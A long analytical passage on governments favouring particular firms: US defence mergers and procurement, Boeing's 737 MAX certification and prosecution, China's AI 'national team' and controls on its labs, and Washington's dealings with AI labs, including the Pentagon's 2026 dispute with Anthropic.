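The mergers affected some of the Pentagon's purchases much more than others. Carril and Duggan (2020) used those differences to measure the mergers' effects in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*. They sorted 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001 into 97 categories of goods and services. For each category they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Two firms with 10 percent each contribute 0.02 to the index (0.1² + 0.1²). If they merge, the new firm contributes 0.04 (0.2²), so the index rises by 0.02.

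Before they merged, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of the market for guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the merger should have raised the concentration index for that market by about 0.02. Martin Marietta also had 20.7 percent of the market for guns and similar weapons, but Lockheed had almost none, so the merger should have changed the index there very little. If mergers alter how the government buys, the change should appear in its purchases of guided missiles but not of guns.

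Carril and Duggan found that a rise of 0.02 in the index increased the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. It also moved about 5 percent of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. Under a fixed price of $100 million, a firm that spends $120 million loses $20 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the firm's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers bear the overrun. As a check, they looked at the markets that the blocked merger of 1998 would have concentrated and found no similar increase in uncompetitive awards.

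Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers made weapons more expensive. Relative to other markets, spending fell in those that the mergers concentrated most, and officials there modified fewer contracts after signing them. Carril and Duggan also compared 118 major weapons programmes run by merging firms with 76 run by other firms. Total programme costs rose 1 to 2 percent more at the merging firms, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that a company which earns most of its revenue from one customer hesitates to overcharge it, because that customer also decides who gets the next contract.

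Their explanation is plausible, but the estimate for major programmes is so imprecise that costs could have risen by more than 10 percent. The records also don't include unit prices or quality, so they wouldn't reveal whether a contractor charged the same but tested less. Carril and Duggan raise this possibility, and add that a few giant firms might find it easier to capture the officials who buy from them. Their data end in 2001, so they exclude most of the weapons that the merged companies went on to design.

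### Letting small firms propose their own ideas

By the late 2010s, Air Force officials feared that the merged contractors were no longer inventing enough. The Air Force already gave small firms research awards, usually for tightly specified products. For example, it sought an affordable, durable coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

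*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those that ranked above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the award.

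Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting another kind of military contract by 11.4 percentage points, from an average of about 17 percent. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a tightly specified award had none of these effects, but it made the firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Some companies had apparently become good at winning small research grants without ever selling the military a product.

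The open competition attracted younger firms, many from places like Silicon Valley, which might have done better under any scheme. But the advantage also appeared among firms that had previously applied for specified awards, so the freedom to propose their own ideas seems to have helped. Anduril, a start-up that makes military software and drones, got its first federal contract through the open programme in 2019. Five years later the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new drone, ahead of Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

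The study compares two ways of buying from small firms, so it cannot show that the mergers caused a decline in invention. Patents and venture capital are also indirect evidence of military value, and one of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force. The new contracts are stronger evidence, because other military offices had to decide that the products were worth buying. An open call costs little and does not require breaking up a contractor, but it is less useful for buying something like a submarine, which few start-ups can offer to build.

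### Boeing's merger and its in-house certifiers

Boeing agreed in December 1996 to buy McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of large airliners. McDonnell Douglas was winning only a few percent of new airliner orders, and a month earlier the Pentagon had dropped it from the contest to build the next fighter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed the merger in 1997 because it concluded that McDonnell Douglas no longer had much influence on competition for airliners. The European Commission threatened to prohibit the merger, and American officials talked of trade retaliation. The European Commission then allowed it after Boeing promised not to enforce twenty-year exclusive deals with three US airlines. In her 2024 speech, Khan quoted a White House adviser who had called Boeing the "de facto national champion" in the 1990s.

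Boeing's airliners still needed safety certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. American regulators had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades, because the government could not hire enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and supervise them directly, but in 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage them. By the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the FAA, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

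There is a reasonable case for delegation. The engineer who designed a wing usually understands it better than a visiting official, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on such engineers. The danger is that the managers who need a certificate by a certain date also decide the engineer's pay and promotion. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate still more.

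### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. Both aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS corrected for this by pushing the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

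Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the system was dangerous even for pilots who knew about it, because one faulty sensor could cause it to take over the controls. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeal ruling in the later criminal case, is therefore too narrow in attributing the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to the system.

In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which blamed production pressure, concealment by Boeing and deference by the FAA.

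The pressure came largely from Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its competing A320 in 2010. Boeing wanted to offer a new 737 quickly and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked his superiors to stop the production line, but they kept it running.

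Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". It went on assuming that airline pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 its staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to this.

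The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It did not ground the MAX until 13 March 2019, after the second crash and after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

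Japanese regulators before the Fukushima accident had similarly let operators write the justification for leaving out a safeguard. Officials in both countries depended on the companies' engineers to judge a complicated machine, and neither company had told them everything. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new Boeing employee who would act on the agency's behalf, and banned managers from interfering with those employees. The FAA had already taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

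### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, promising to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the terms. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

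In February 2020 the department told a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families that it was not investigating Boeing, and it negotiated the agreement without consulting the families. Judge Reed O'Connor later ruled that this violated their rights as crime victims.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. In May the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. One of his objections was that Boeing could veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

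In May 2025, with a trial approaching, the department agreed not to prosecute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in return Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, which covered a fine, money for the victims' families and improvements to its own safety and quality controls. The new fine was again $243.6 million, and Boeing would spend about $455 million of the total on its own compliance and safety. Boeing would have a consultant it could choose itself instead of an independent monitor.

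O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He called prosecutors' claim that they might lose at trial "unserious", because they had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive. But a judge may refuse to dismiss a charge only if prosecutors have acted in bad faith or failed to consult the victims, and he found that they had done neither.

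Some of the families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The Justice Department can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

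Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were due to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Boeing has no indemnity like that of the nuclear contractors, so the families could also sue. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the crash in Ethiopia (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Only one person, a Boeing technical pilot, stood trial on criminal charges over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him.

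### Did the government need Boeing too much to punish it?

A conviction could have led federal agencies to bar Boeing from new contracts, and federal contracts brought in more than a third of its revenue. The Justice Department's guidelines allow prosecutors to consider the harm a conviction would do to employees, shareholders and the public. A ban would also have been awkward because the Air Force had chosen Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, in March 2025, two months before prosecutors agreed to drop the case.

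But nobody has produced a document for Boeing like the defense secretary's 1953 letter on behalf of AT&T. Prosecutors justified the 2025 agreement by citing the fine, the victims' fund, Boeing's improved compliance and the uncertainty of a trial. In 2024 they had been willing to make Boeing a convicted felon, when the military needed it just as much, so dependence alone can't explain the change. Between the two agreements, a judge rejected the first and the administration changed. Prosecutors have also deferred charges against large banks, which make no weapons. The military's needs may have influenced the Boeing case, but the public evidence does not establish that they did.

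An earlier scandal offers better evidence about dependence. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition to launch military satellites. It suspended Boeing's rocket units from new contracts for 20 months and moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed Martin. It could do this because it had a second supplier, though it still granted Boeing exceptions for some launches. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses. The FTC expected the merger to reduce competition but accepted it after the Pentagon argued that national security required it. The Air Force could not have repeated the punishment for nearly a decade afterwards, because it had no second supplier until SpaceX qualified to compete.

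The FAA was able to penalise Boeing's airliner business by limiting production. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it capped MAX output at 38 aircraft a month, and it did not raise the cap until October 2025. The cap cost Boeing money every month without closing a factory or stopping work on a fighter, and the company could end it by improving its work.

### Khan and the Lexington Institute

Lina Khan used Boeing as her main example in arguing against national champions. She said that once Boeing had no American rival, it could innovate more slowly and make worse aircraft, and that it consistently spent less on research than Airbus. Its executives came to see skilled workers as a cost and moved production elsewhere.

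The Lexington Institute, a think tank that has received money from Boeing and other defence contractors, replied in *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard*. It argued that American technology companies face global competition, above all from China, and that only very large firms can pay for projects such as a $20 billion chip factory. It quoted Dorothy Robyn, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, who said the United States had "eschewed a national-champion strategy", whereas Europe had used one to build Airbus.

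The reply never mentions Boeing, Khan's best example. Robyn's statement is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the Pentagon helped pay for mergers in the 1990s. Lexington is right that some products need enormous firms, but that doesn't show that a country needs only one of them.

Its point about global competition does weaken Khan's account of Boeing. Boeing had a capable rival throughout, and it rushed the MAX to compete with a better Airbus. Managers with a secure monopoly could have taken more time. Airbus was itself a national champion, with government shareholders and loans, and it had no comparable disaster, so government favour alone cannot explain what went wrong at Boeing either. McDonnell Douglas might well have stopped making airliners even if the FTC had blocked the 1997 merger. Khan cited Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, on the merger's effects, but even he said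 that it had "started a changing culture" at Boeing. A merger can change a company's culture by bringing in new managers, whether or not it reduces competition.

Khan's warning that Boeing risked becoming too big to fail holds up better. Most airlines stayed with Boeing after MAX crashes killed 346 people, because Airbus had sold its competing aircraft years in advance and an airline that cancelled its MAX orders would have waited a long time for replacements. Competition had given Boeing a reason to hurry, but customers had little power to punish it for the result. The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

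## China's chosen AI companies since 2017

China's government made a bargain over AI five years before ChatGPT, whereas the governments in the earlier cases favoured makers of weapons, telephones or aircraft. On 15 November 2017, its Ministry of Science and Technology named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead different branches of the industry, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. State media called them the "national team", as in Guo's *AI 'national team' to boost technological development in China*, and expected them to help build a world-leading industry by 2030.

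### A field for each firm

The state assigned each company a field and gave it access to something the state controlled. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) sets out the terms for the first four and for SenseTime, which joined in 2018.

| Company | Field | What officials opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Space to test them |
| Alibaba | City management | City infrastructure |
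| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech | The judicial system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

In return, each company had to run an "open innovation platform", where smaller firms could use its data, software tools and computing resources. It also had to do research, support start-ups and send the ministry an annual progress report. Police forces, courts and city governments gained capable suppliers.

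These duties were light. An annual report is a much weaker check than the export targets South Korea set for its shipyards, and DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built such platforms anyway. Members also helped write technical standards for their fields, and Alibaba was responsible for ensuring that other firms using its city system obeyed the law. Boeing's engineers had a similar double role when they certified their employer's aircraft.

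But the ministry did not give any company a monopoly. It expanded the team to 15 companies by August 2019 and kept accepting applications. Many members competed in one another's fields. A second ministry planned to support up to three companies in each of 17 areas, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'*. China's internet controls already kept many foreign services out, which helped every domestic firm, listed or not.

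The status that came with being chosen also hurt these companies abroad. In October 2019 the United States put iFlytek, SenseTime and several other surveillance suppliers on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang, so American companies needed a licence to sell them technology.

### Police footage and commercial software

The best evidence on what companies gained comes from facial recognition, SenseTime's field. The software must be trained on enormous numbers of faces, preferably seen from many angles, and Chinese police have far more footage of faces than any company. A firm that wins a police contract might train its software on that footage and then sell a version to shops that want to track their customers. But police work might also occupy the engineers who would have built the version for shops.

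In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested which effect was larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched for them in about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms have to register new software with the government, so the researchers could count each company's products. They trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

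The researchers could not see how much footage each company received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras per resident in the area that awarded the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area was above the median, and compared companies whose first security contract was data-rich with companies whose first was data-poor. Any government contract can bring money and connections, so comparing two groups of contractors helps isolate the effect of the data.

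Police work did not crowd out commercial work. Over three years, the data-rich group released 1.9 more commercial products than the other group (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. It also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 percent.

The companies that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded. However, the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the researchers found that access to capital, reputation and local connections did not explain the result. The sorting of products is less reliable, because the network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time. The number of products is also a poor measure of their value, though the result held when the researchers counted only major releases.

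The same gains may not have followed in hospitals or courts. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes police data as a kind of subsidy, but notes that institutional and technical obstacles made it harder for government and companies to share data in other sectors.

### Unrest and the demand for surveillance

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined why the police were buying AI by matching purchases with a database of protests and other unrest in each area. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

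Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives the police no obvious reason to change their software orders months later. This estimate was larger, at just under 0.40 standard deviations.

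The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas where the police already had more facial-recognition AI than in areas where they had less. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, although that estimate is imprecise. AI bought by other government agencies had no detectable effect, so the reduction in unrest probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more technology.

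Companies also gained. Those whose first security contract came from an area with recent unrest released about ten more products within two years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The increase of ten products is much larger than the 1.9 in the earlier study, partly because it covers all software and because it compares companies' output before and after the contract instead of comparing two kinds of contractor. The likelihood of exporting rose from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

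China's chosen AI companies did what the state wanted, and accountability suffered because their product helped officials prevent protest. The people in the footage had no say in the bargain. In most of the older bargains, accountability suffered when a firm failed to do what the state wanted or hid what it had done.

Both studies concern an earlier generation of AI. Today's general-purpose models learn mainly from text and code, and the police have no comparable advantage in collecting either. The scarcest input is now computing power. The studies are a better guide to what a government could offer AI companies in fields where it holds unique records, such as health care, than to what it could offer a frontier lab.

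### Punishing the chosen companies

Being on the national team did not protect a company from the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, officials stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. Ma was then not seen in public for nearly three months. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a detention, but the Chinese authorities never confirmed that he was detained.

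The Chinese state largely tolerated the dominance of its internet companies until 2021. That April the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform, and in July it ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music licences.

The fine on Alibaba was 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019, which hurt the company but did not threaten its survival. Officials could risk imposing it partly because Alibaba had strong domestic rivals, whereas the US Air Force, after 2006, had no replacement for Boeing's rocket business. Officials also faced no independent court or legislature that might stop them. That made their threats credible, but it also frightened investors, who could not tell what the next offence would be. Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value in the two years after Ma's speech, though lockdowns and slower consumer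 spending contributed.

The state also took golden shares, usually 1 percent of a subsidiary. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors later took similar stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent. These holdings are smaller than the 5 percent stake OpenAI has offered the US government. They are also far too small to make the Chinese treasury depend on the dividends, whereas Britain's majority stake in Anglo-Persian gave ministers a financial reason not to quarrel with the company's managers.

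Outsiders don't know how often these directors have blocked a decision, and the directors may rarely need to. Communist Party rules call for a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and after 2020 managers knew what could happen to a company that displeased the leadership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes other means of control, including model registration, government orders and the allocation of computing power. It concludes that Beijing has little need to nationalise a lab because it can already steer one.

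### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the state's present hold

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. The next month its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting of entrepreneurs with President Xi Jinping. Ma also attended, and many observers took the meeting as a sign that the crackdown was over.

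DeepSeek had never belonged to the national team, but the state soon imposed duties on it. Early in 2026 its researchers came under travel controls, and other private labs then began asking top staff to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May, leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had previously restricted travel mainly for nuclear scientists, senior public researchers and executives of state companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*.

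On 15 September new rules allowed officials to bar citizens who endangered the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Later that month, some executives learned that their spouses and children would also need permission to leave, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The summary links the controls to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, a deal that Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo.

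These controls may keep knowledge in China for a few years, but they give ambitious young engineers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission to leave. The Cairo Review describes a general danger of "gradual over-steering", in which supervision drives away the researchers and slows the experiments that made the labs valuable.

Officials have also pushed labs towards Chinese chips. In 2025 they reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's processors, but the training runs kept failing and the company went back to chips from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. That September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A guaranteed home market may help Huawei improve, but in the meantime weaker equipment holds the labs back.

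Moonshot, a Beijing lab founded in 2023, shows how much Chinese developers still rely on foreign computing power. Its Kimi K3 model approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). Moonshot soon had to suspend new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

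Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia servers and using others in Thailand. He also said it had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November, American law still did not stop Chinese customers from renting computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips, and Moonshot was reportedly looking for it in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

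Washington restricted such rentals later that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another lab, Z.ai, had planned to release its next large model in November but may have to wait until 2027, according to Reuters, cited in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). The US government has more influence than Beijing over how quickly these labs can train models, although Beijing can control where their employees travel.

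It is less clear what the labs do for China's armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence of deep involvement, and contrasts this with American labs' work for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 an unnamed American official alleged, without publishing proof, that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Secrecy would hide much of the evidence for or against such involvement.

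### Choosing champions early

The ministry could not have chosen DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai in 2017, because Z.ai was founded in 2019 and the other two in 2023. Several of the original choices were still sound. Baidu now runs driverless taxis in many cities, and Alibaba makes some of the world's most widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But officials were better at recognising capable companies than at predicting which kind of AI would matter. They had picked Alibaba to manage traffic and city services, and the first list did not include general-purpose language models as a field.

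This mistake did China little harm because choosing some companies did not shut out others. DeepSeek could use a hedge fund's money, and Moonshot could raise money from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. If China had given Baidu or iFlytek the sole right to train large models, DeepSeek would have needed a rival's permission to start. Britain took a bigger risk when it merged its main computer makers in 1968.

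Some kinds of state support may have helped the newcomers succeed. They hired graduates of state-funded universities and sold to a home market where the main American chatbots were not officially available. Z.ai also took money from several city governments. People remember the few start-ups that succeeded and forget the many that closed, so private investors may have been no better than the ministry at choosing companies.

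Choosing companies early would be riskier now than it was in 2017. The ministry was then mostly handing out data and recognition, which it could easily extend to another company. Computing power is harder to share because two labs can't use the same chip at the same time. If Beijing decides which labs get the best domestic chips, a promising lab that it overlooks may be unable to train a competitive model.

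## Contracts, release controls and equity stakes between Washington and the labs, 2023 to 2026

Washington began with much less control over American AI labs than Beijing had over Chinese ones. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release, share information about risks, and guard their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. In return they got good publicity and perhaps some influence over later rules. The government had no direct way to punish a company that broke its promise.

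That October President Joe Biden made part of this compulsory. He issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, requiring developers of powerful models to give the government safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but the Cairo Review credits it with making it normal for the state to examine large AI projects.

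### Control without ownership

In 2024 two AI governance researchers forecast that Washington would take control of the labs in small steps, which they called soft nationalisation. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Officials might start by monitoring a lab's data and later station liaisons inside it, for example, or start with advisers and later take seats on the board. The researchers thought outright seizure very unlikely, because several of the labs belonged to companies worth more than $1 trillion and officials could probably get what national security seemed to require without buying any of them.

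The 2024 forecast has been largely right so far about the direction of change. The Cairo Review similarly predicted in 2026 that the labs would end up like weapons makers, privately owned but subject to security clearances, compulsory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. But the 2024 forecast was that officials would combine levers to suit the circumstances, and in 2026 they improvised much of what they did.

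### A guarantee for data centres

The labs also wanted help from Washington. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the computing power the company planned to buy. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab borrows $100 billion for data centres and lenders want 9 percent interest. If the Treasury promises to repay them if the lab defaults, they might accept 5 percent, which would save the lab $4 billion a year. As with Britain's guarantee of ICL's loans in 1981, taxpayers would pay only if the lab defaulted, but they could then owe most of the $100 billion.

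Critics attacked the idea at once. Friar restated it as a general call for industry and government to play their parts, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Britain had no similar group of firms that could have replaced ICL.

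Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compared the suggestion with federal support for railways in the 1860s. Congress gave the companies land and cheap loans in return for low rates on the government's own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single line got no such terms and could pay up to twice as much per unit of weight for a short haul as other customers paid for a longer one on a route with competing railways. Congress did not create a commission to stop this discrimination until 1887. Brookings concluded that any public money for AI should come with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. Businesses can usually switch between AI labs, so the danger of overcharging is smaller for now, but it would grow if only one lab received a federal guarantee.

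### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, and the company later built special versions for them. It obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms let the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

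In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons on its own. It objected to surveillance because Congress had written the law before AI could analyse information about so many people at once. If the law does not account for what AI can do, a promise to follow it gives citizens little protection.

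The department's supporters also made a democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, accepted that a company may refuse military business. It objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company for permission whenever they needed an exception, which would be a poor arrangement during a battle.

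On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

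Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Michael. On 4 March Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about draft contract language, "I think we are very close here."

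### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued, and the administration appealed, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict.

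| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Lin also struck down the wider bans on agencies and contractors | Claude stays out of the department's systems |

Lin relied on evidence, which the government had not rebutted, that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model, shut it down or see what officials type into it once the department has installed it. Government lawyers conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them.

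Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, which came the same month Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

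The two definitions explain part of the disagreement, but not why two courts looked at the same weeks of argument and reached opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive.

Katsas was right that a developer can change how its next model behaves. But this is true of every lab, including one that has signed an "all lawful uses" clause, and the department tests new Claude models before approving them. Hegseth could also have imposed a much smaller penalty by ending the department's $200 million agreement with Anthropic, which would have been an ordinary commercial decision. He told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them. Anthropic says the designation has instead cost it billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

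Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In most of the older bargains, the state struggled to find a threat it could carry out without doing itself too much harm. Hegseth could carry out a severe one because several labs offered similar products. Even so, he ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department found a replacement, and by April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

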